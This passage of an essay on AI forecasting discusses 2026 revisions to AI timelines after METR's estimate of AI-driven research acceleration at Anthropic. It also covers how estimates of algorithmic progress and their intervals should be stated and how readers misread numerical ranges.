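The April revision had several kinds of causes. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists new evidence, such as results for Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models, along with further analysis of old data points and METR's switch to a new set of tasks, which gave a faster trend. These changes led Kokotajlo to shorten the assumed doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him.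 This last change is the hardest for others to check, and it draws on a model whose results had already affected the trend.

In August the team's forecast dates barely moved, and the team said it had become somewhat more confident. In November, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, accepted METR's assessment that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and estimated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7× speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the team's model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The team's forecasts now all put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

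A forecaster should update a lot on an event they gave a 4% chance, provided it happened. Suppose someone had put 10% on a "fast" scenario for AI progress, in which a speed-up of 1.7× by November had a 50% chance, and 90% on a "slow" scenario, in which it had a 4% chance. If the speed-up is certain, the probability of the fast scenario rises from 10% to 58%. But forecasters observed METR's estimate of the speed-up, not the speed-up itself. If METR had a 20% chance of reaching the same estimate in the slow scenario, the probability of the fast scenario rises only to 22%.

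METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3× to 3×. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. In one method, the AI Futures Project kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates. This treats the estimates as fact unless the range of accepted futures is as wide as METR's own uncertainty.

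Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people revised their estimates too fast. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, then changed his mind. He thinks Anthropic probably also increased the compute it uses for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. He also doubts the staff polls, with their reported gains of up to 12×. By his calculation, even a 7× gain would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. A survey at OpenAI implied a gain of about 1.3×. These are good reasons to attribute less of the speed-up to AI, but they don't show that the speed-up was smaller.

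Halstead's forecast allows a rough check on whether the year's total movement was excessive. In August, Halstead put 60% on an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A log-normal distribution fitted to the time remaining has a variance of about 0.45 in base-10 logs. Kokotajlo's April revision cut the remaining time from about 43 months to 27, a squared change of 0.04 on that scale. If the November median was around September 2027, where one of the team's simple extrapolations put it, the November revision cut the time from 26 months to 10, which adds 0.17. The total of roughly 0.2 is less than half the variance implied by Halstead's figures. The comparison mixes two people and two milestones, but it gives no sign that the moves were too large.

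### Slow forecasters or a faster rate?

The 2026 revisions all moved the dates earlier. Repeated moves in one direction are a typical sign of underreaction, because a forecaster who had moved far enough the first time would be as likely to overshoot as to fall short. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most groups of forecasters, Todd included, had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. But three moves in a row are only weak evidence of underreaction, since a perfect forecaster's three moves would all go the same way about a quarter of the time if each was equally likely to be earlier or later. Kokotajlo's previous revisions had also moved the dates later.

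The other explanation is that the rate itself changed. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A forecaster can tell the two explanations apart by applying the new method to the old data. A slow result for the old period means that the rate has risen, while a fast one means that the earlier estimate was wrong. For time horizons, the older models still show the slower trend, so at least part of the change is real. For software progress, there is too little data from before 2024 to run the same test properly, though Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years.

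A forecaster who allows for such change should move further when evidence arrives. In the earlier example, suppose the belief in 3× described the rate in 2023, and that the rate could easily have changed by a factor of two since then. The variance of the belief about today's rate is then 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 instead of 0.09. The same study, with an error of 0.6, gets a weight of one third, and the estimate moves to 5.2× instead of 4.2×. Change in the true rate also increases the amount of movement in the estimate that is consistent with a given interval. But the true rate would typically have to change by a factor of nearly eight within the year for twelve monthly moves by a factor of two to be consistent with an interval of 2× to 50×.

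METR's finding suggests that large changes are possible. Suppose that before the speed-up, Anthropic's software improved by 10× a year and its training compute grew by 4×, for a combined 40×. If METR's "twice as fast" refers to a scale on which equal steps need equal ratios of compute, the combined rate becomes 40², or 1,600× a year. Tadepalli notes that METR did not attribute much of the acceleration to training compute. If training compute still grows by 4× a year, software must be improving by 400×. A speed-up of 1.3×, the low end of METR's range, would give 30× instead. If software had been improving by 3× a year before the speed-up rather than 10×, doubling the pace would give 36×.

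A forecaster should not average the 400× with the old 10×, because the 400× is calculated from the 10× and is not a second measurement. Someone who finds 400× unbelievable has to reject one of the inputs, and the historical rate of 10× is as reasonable to reject as METR's estimate. The baseline also matters, because Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the pace as twice that of a year ago, not twice the historical rate. These claims differ if progress had already sped up by late 2025.

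You can't tell from one person's revisions whether they overreact or underreact. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of best guesses, however wild, could come from a perfectly rational forecaster who started out uncertain enough. A stated interval rules out only a few of these series. If Ho stated his interval honestly, the chance that his squared movements will add up to 1.09 or more is at most 0.30/1.09, or about 27%. It would take about 66 moves by a factor of two to bring that bound below 5%. Forecasters who want to know whether they overreact will learn more by recording their estimates and intervals on many questions, as the participants in the geopolitical tournament did.

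## How should the estimate be reported?

Forecasters can learn from an old estimate only if they can tell what it referred to and what would have counted against it. Their readers need the same information sooner. For a rate as uncertain as software progress, a usable statement has seven parts:

1. *The quantity and the period.* Catch-up progress can be several times faster than progress at the frontier, and the rate may have changed since 2023, so a bare "10× a year" could be right about one thing and wrong about another.
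2. *The type of central estimate.* With a range as wide as Ho's, the mean is about twice the median.
3. *The interval and its probability.* "2× to 50×" is a much bolder claim at 95% than at 50%. Readers also need to know how much probability lies beyond each end.
4. *What the interval covers.* Most published error bars leave out doubt about the study's method. Readers who don't know whether a range includes that doubt can't tell whether to widen it.
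5. *The main sources.* Two forecasters who both relied on the same compute figures are not independent witnesses, and a reader can only discover this if both name their sources.
6. *Resilience.* This is how little the forecaster expects the estimate to move with more evidence or thought. Someone deciding whether to act now or wait for a better figure needs to know it.
7. *What would change it.* A forecaster who names a possible result in advance, and says how far it would move the estimate, can't easily explain that result away later.

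### Ho's and Scher's statements

Ho published his statement for Epoch AI and Scher published his for MIRI. Both include more of these parts than most published estimates do.

| Part | Ho, February 2026 | Scher, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | All training compute, including post-training; no choice between catch-up and frontier | Catch-up progress, including post-training |
| Period | The present | The last couple of years and the next one |
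| Central estimate | 10×, a "best guess" | 20×, "likely" |
| Interval | 2× to 50×, 80% | 2× to 200×, 80% |
| What it covers | His own belief, labelled a credible interval | His own belief, labelled a confidence interval |
| Sources | A table of studies with their intervals | His own analysis and the earlier literature |
| Resilience | Might change with the day and his breakfast | A "quick analysis that might have major mistakes" |
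| What would change it | Research he would like to see, without saying how it would move him | A dated prediction and an offer to bet |

Scher's statement is easier to test because he chose one quantity and attached a forecast to it, but Ho's is easier to trace back to its evidence. Ho also used the correct name for his interval. Scher called his a "confidence interval", and a reader who took that literally would look for a statistical procedure that doesn't exist.

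Both are weakest on resilience. Ho warns in his remark about breakfast that his number is unstable, but he doesn't say whether it wavers between 9× and 11× or between 3× and 30×. Scher warns that his analysis may contain mistakes, and he doesn't say how far his 20× would move if someone found one.

### A model statement

The following statement has all seven parts. Its median and interval come from the imaginary forecaster who answered the four-step question earlier, and the rest is one way that forecaster might complete it.

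> The median estimate is that better algorithms and data cut the total training compute, including post-training, that a leading developer needed for a given ability by 6× a year, on average, over 2024 and 2025. The 80% credible interval is 1.5× to 50×, with a 10% chance that the rate was lower and a 10% chance that it was higher. The interval is a personal belief that allows for faults in the studies' methods and data, but not for other definitions of ability. The median rests mainly on the comparison of three model families by Ho and colleagues. The lower end rests on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, and the upper end on studies of catch-up progress. There is an 80% chance that the median would be between 4× and 9× after another week of studying the same evidence. It would fall to about 4× if developers revealed that post-training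 compute had grown from almost nothing to equal pre-training compute over the two years. It would rise to about 10× if new model families gained as little from extra compute as LLaMA 3.1 did.

The rate falls to about 4× a year if the later models used twice as much compute as the studies counted. A measured gain of 36× over two years would then really be 18×, or 4.2× a year.

The reported numbers are rounded by different amounts. Rounding the median from 6.3× to 6× changes it by 5%, which is negligible when the interval spans a factor of 33. Rounding it to the nearest power of ten would make it 10×, and over three years that would turn a total of 216× into 1,000×. The lower end stays at 1.5× because rounding it to 2× would be a large proportional change, and would raise the chance of a rate below the stated end from 10% to about 15%. The upper end can be given as 50×, since nobody could justify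 choosing 47× or 53× instead. Calculations that use the estimate should start from the unrounded figures and round only the result.

### Should thin evidence get a number at all?

Ho's post gives both a phrase and a number. He writes "several times per year" because he does not want to signal too much confidence, and thinks the evidence is too poor to declare that progress is "3× per year" or any other particular number. A paragraph later he gives 10×, with an interval. This is consistent, because he objects to stating a number confidently and the interval shows his uncertainty. But the phrase conveys very little without the number. People who believe in 3× and 9× can both agree to "several times", although over three years they expect gains of 27× and 729×.

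Vague words have caused serious misunderstandings. In a story retold in *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, an adviser wrote that the plan for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 had a "fair chance". The adviser later said this had meant 25%, but President Kennedy took the words to be more encouraging. Vagueness can also hide agreement. Scher assumed that the commenter who criticised his method expected much slower progress, and offered to bet. The commenter thought a bet would take too much time to settle and wrote down a forecast instead. Scher found that their predictions were quite similar.

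One compromise is to keep the words but define each as a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Egg Syntax (2024), in *AIS terminology proposal*, urged AI safety researchers to standardise their terms in a similar way. However, readers don't reliably adopt the official meanings. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes a study in 24 countries in which members of the public read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers come closer to the intended meanings when the numbers appear next to the words, according to earlier research cited in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, but then the numbers convey most of the information.

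Even a reader who knows the scale can't tell exactly what probability a forecaster means by "likely". Suppose two forecasters have a median of 10× and both write that the rate is "likely" between 2× and 50×. If one means 66% and the other 89%, their 80% intervals are about 1.2× to 87× and 2.8× to 36×.

The IPCC also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of a result. Confidence is a rating, from very low to very high, of how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, so he might report an 80% chance of 2× to 50× with low confidence.

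Rating the evidence separately from the range is useful when the range is a study's error bar, because the rating covers faults that the error bar leaves out. With a credible interval, the rating can mislead, because Ho's 80% interval should already allow for poor evidence and a reader who sees "low confidence" may widen it a second time. *Making sense of uncertainty* (Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that describing uncertainty as "high" or "low" helped people notice it, but led some to give it so much weight that they made choices at odds with their own values. A forecaster who rates the evidence should therefore add that the interval already allows for its quality.

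A more radical view is that thin evidence can't justify any single probability. If a forecaster can't explain why the chance of a rate below 2× is 10% and not 15%, perhaps they should report "10% to 15%", which philosophers call an imprecise probability. But the forecaster will find it no easier to explain why the range stops at 15% and not 17%. The range may also fail to settle a decision, for example if someone should act only when the chance is above 12%. The range is most useful for checking whether the decision would be the same at 10% and at 15%. If it would, the missing precision doesn't matter. If not, the forecaster knows which judgment needs more work.

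### Resilience instead of imprecision

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), the forecaster Gregory Lewis proposes a different remedy for false precision. He would keep an exact estimate, such as 0.37, and add that another hour's thought might move it up or down by a factor of two. He accepts that an exact figure can sound more authoritative than it should, but replacing it with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" discards information.

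Part of Lewis's case comes from research on forecasting tournaments, which found that rounding people's probabilities into seven bins made everyone less accurate, including mediocre forecasters. Typical forecasters lost only about 1% of their accuracy, so this is a reason to avoid coarse rounding, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell 37% from 38%. His other argument is that rounding errors carry into later calculations. If an analyst rounds a 12% risk of famine to 10%, every later estimate of the value of preventing famine is a sixth too low.

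Lewis suggests giving a standard error or credible interval when people can expect to learn the true value, and an expected movement when they can't. An estimate of software progress needs both, because the interval shows how uncertain the forecaster is about the rate, while the expected movement shows how much the estimate might change with more thought. *Disentangling Some Important Forecasting Concepts/Terms* lists best estimates and resilience among the ideas that people often confuse.

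The estimate in the model statement is very uncertain but fairly resilient, because rereading would not resolve most of the doubt. The forecaster gives an 80% probability that a week's work would move the median by less than a factor of 1.5. By Augenblick and Rabin's rule, movement of that size on a log scale accounts for only about 5% of the interval's variance. After the week, the 80% interval would still span a factor of about 30, down from 33.

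One reader of Lewis's post objected that listeners will hear the number and ignore the rest, so someone in a pub who hears "12.4%" will assume the speaker is an expert, even if the speaker has read almost nothing on the subject. Lewis replied that people will anchor on whatever number they hear, so it might as well be the most accurate one, and that "roughly 12%" may soften the impression. This reply addresses anchoring better than unearned authority. The problem is smaller for software progress, since a forecaster can round to 6× and lose almost nothing.

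Another objection is that resilience is itself a guess, and people may be bad at guessing it. That is true, but a forecaster can test the guess within a week by doing the extra work and seeing where the median ends up. The test only works if the forecaster honestly reconsiders the estimate, because a median will also stay the same if nobody reconsiders it.

Forecasters who state how resilient an estimate is must also specify what is being added, such as another week with the same evidence or another year of new studies. METR's report on Anthropic changed several forecasters' estimates more in a fortnight than months of rereading old studies would have. A forecaster who says only that an estimate is "fairly robust" leaves the reader to guess which condition is meant.

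### How readers take a range

Some experts leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. The range had no effect on trust in the people who wrote the report.

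Most ranges in these experiments were far narrower than Ho's, but one was comparable. A news text reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, which spans a factor of nearly 13. Trust in the number hardly changed when readers saw both the estimate and the range, but it fell when they saw the range alone. Writing "an estimated 116,000" had no effect because readers didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty. In the team's trial on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers, a numerical range again did not reduce trust.

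*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for COVID-19. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence reduced trust in the source. A second study, in the UK, found no loss of trust from ranges around projected deaths. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either study.

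These results support giving a best guess with a numerical range, though they concern official statistics, not one person's judgment about a rate nobody can observe. They also measure trust rather than understanding. Without context, people notice that there is a range more than its size. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly.

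Readers also disagree about which values inside a range are most likely. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people in the experiments in *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) divided fairly evenly between treating all values as equally likely and favouring the middle, and that a few thought the extremes most likely. Skill with numbers may not resolve this disagreement. More numerate people were more likely to favour the middle in Dieckmann and colleagues' studies, but *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that they were more prone to treat the values as about equally likely.

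For software progress this mistake is large. Someone who thinks every value from 2× to 50× is equally likely will take the average to be 26× and will think 83% of the probability within the range lies above 10×, when by Ho's numbers only half of it does. Other readers may rely on the top of the range. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites research on health risks in which people regarded the upper limit as the most reliable figure. *Seeing What You Want to See* found that people's motives and worldviews also affected how they interpreted an unexplained range. A stated best guess or a simple graph reduces these misreadings. For a rate like this one, the graph should have a log scale, and the text should give the probability on each side of the best guess.

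Many people also take a wide range as a sign of ignorance. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed people a wide and a narrow forecast of the same quantity. If the wide forecast includes the whole of the narrow one, it is at least as likely to contain the true value. Yet only about 40% of people chose the wide forecast when asked which was more certain to be correct. Stating the probability seems to help. In another experiment they cite, most people judged a wide interval with 90% probability more certain than a narrow one with 50%.

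They suggest giving two intervals as a compromise. Ho, for example, could fit a log-normal to his numbers and report a 50% interval of about 4× to 23× along with his 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This would satisfy readers who want a narrower range, but it would give everyone more to remember.

People have some reason to prefer narrow answers. In the experiment on the number of United Nations members, the middle of the popular narrow range (140–150) was 14 away from the truth, and the middle of the wide one (50–300) was 16 away, so someone who wanted a single number did no worse by choosing the narrow range. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A forecaster can give that single number as a best guess, without narrowing the interval.

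### How "3× a year" lost its bounds

When people repeat a central estimate, they usually leave out its interval. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is a good case to check because many later writers rely on it. Its interval was 1.8× to 6.3×, which Ho's recalculation widened to 1.5× to 64×.

Scher's summary on MIRI's website gives the result as "about 3×". It states the correct period and the restriction to pre-training, but gives no interval. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* opens with the same result, expressed as a halving "approximately every 8 months", and two other central figures, all three without bounds. Ho points out that several estimates of whether AI research could accelerate itself also depend on the 3× figure.

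Other writers did keep a range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave 2× to 6×. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lists an older estimate for image recognition as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, or 2.5× with a range of 1.8× to 6×. Tadepalli had to keep the study's interval for his pool because his simulation took a distribution as input. Writers who need only one number for a sentence don't have that reason to keep the bounds.

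Losing the range affects how people respond to later evidence. A reader who remembers only "3×" will think that a finding of 10× overturns the old study, even though 10× is within the study's range of 1.5× to 64×.

Scher's own result is likely to be misreported in the same way. The title of his post gives 60×, while his best guess of 20× appears with its interval in the fourth paragraph of the summary. Anyone who cites the title will report three times his best guess and omit an interval that spans a factor of 100.

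METR's time horizons have the same problem. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that readers of METR's web page had to hover over the point for Claude Opus 4.6 to see the very wide interval around its 12-hour estimate. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy," and his colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

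Warnings like Rein's don't reach people who see only the headline figure. It is safer to put the interval in the title or the first sentence, in a form short enough to copy: "6× a year (80% interval 1.5× to 50×)". If there is room for only the best guess or the interval, the interval is more useful, because nobody can work it out from the median alone. When the interval is symmetrical on a log scale, a reader can recover the median by multiplying the ends and taking the square root, which gives 10× for Ho and 20× for Scher. But the experiment on unemployment figures suggests that giving only a range reduces trust somewhat, so a forecaster should leave out the best guess only when there is no alternative.

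### When a very wide interval is still informative

A range as wide as 2× to 50× can still be useful, depending on the decision. Suppose a government requires developers to register any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, because models need about that much compute to gain some dangerous ability. Officials must choose between reviewing the threshold within three years and leaving it alone for ten.

If the rate is constant at 2× a year, three years of progress will reduce the compute needed for that ability to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of the threshold. At 50× a year, it will fall to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ho's interval is far too wide for officials to use it to set a new threshold. But at every rate in the interval, the old threshold will miss most of the runs it was meant to catch, and he gives only a 10% chance that the rate is below 2×. Unless a review is very costly, officials can schedule one without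 knowing whether the rate is 5× or 30×.

The same interval is less helpful when the critical value lies inside it, as Tadepalli's efficiency threshold of about 2.4× a year does. Even if Ho's rate applied to Tadepalli's model, someone who needed to be nearly certain that progress exceeds the threshold would have to wait for better evidence. Scher's wider interval also includes the old figure of 3× a year, but a log-normal fitted to his numbers gives only about a 15% chance that catch-up progress is that slow. A company that had planned for rivals to need a third of its compute after a year should therefore prepare for them to need much less.
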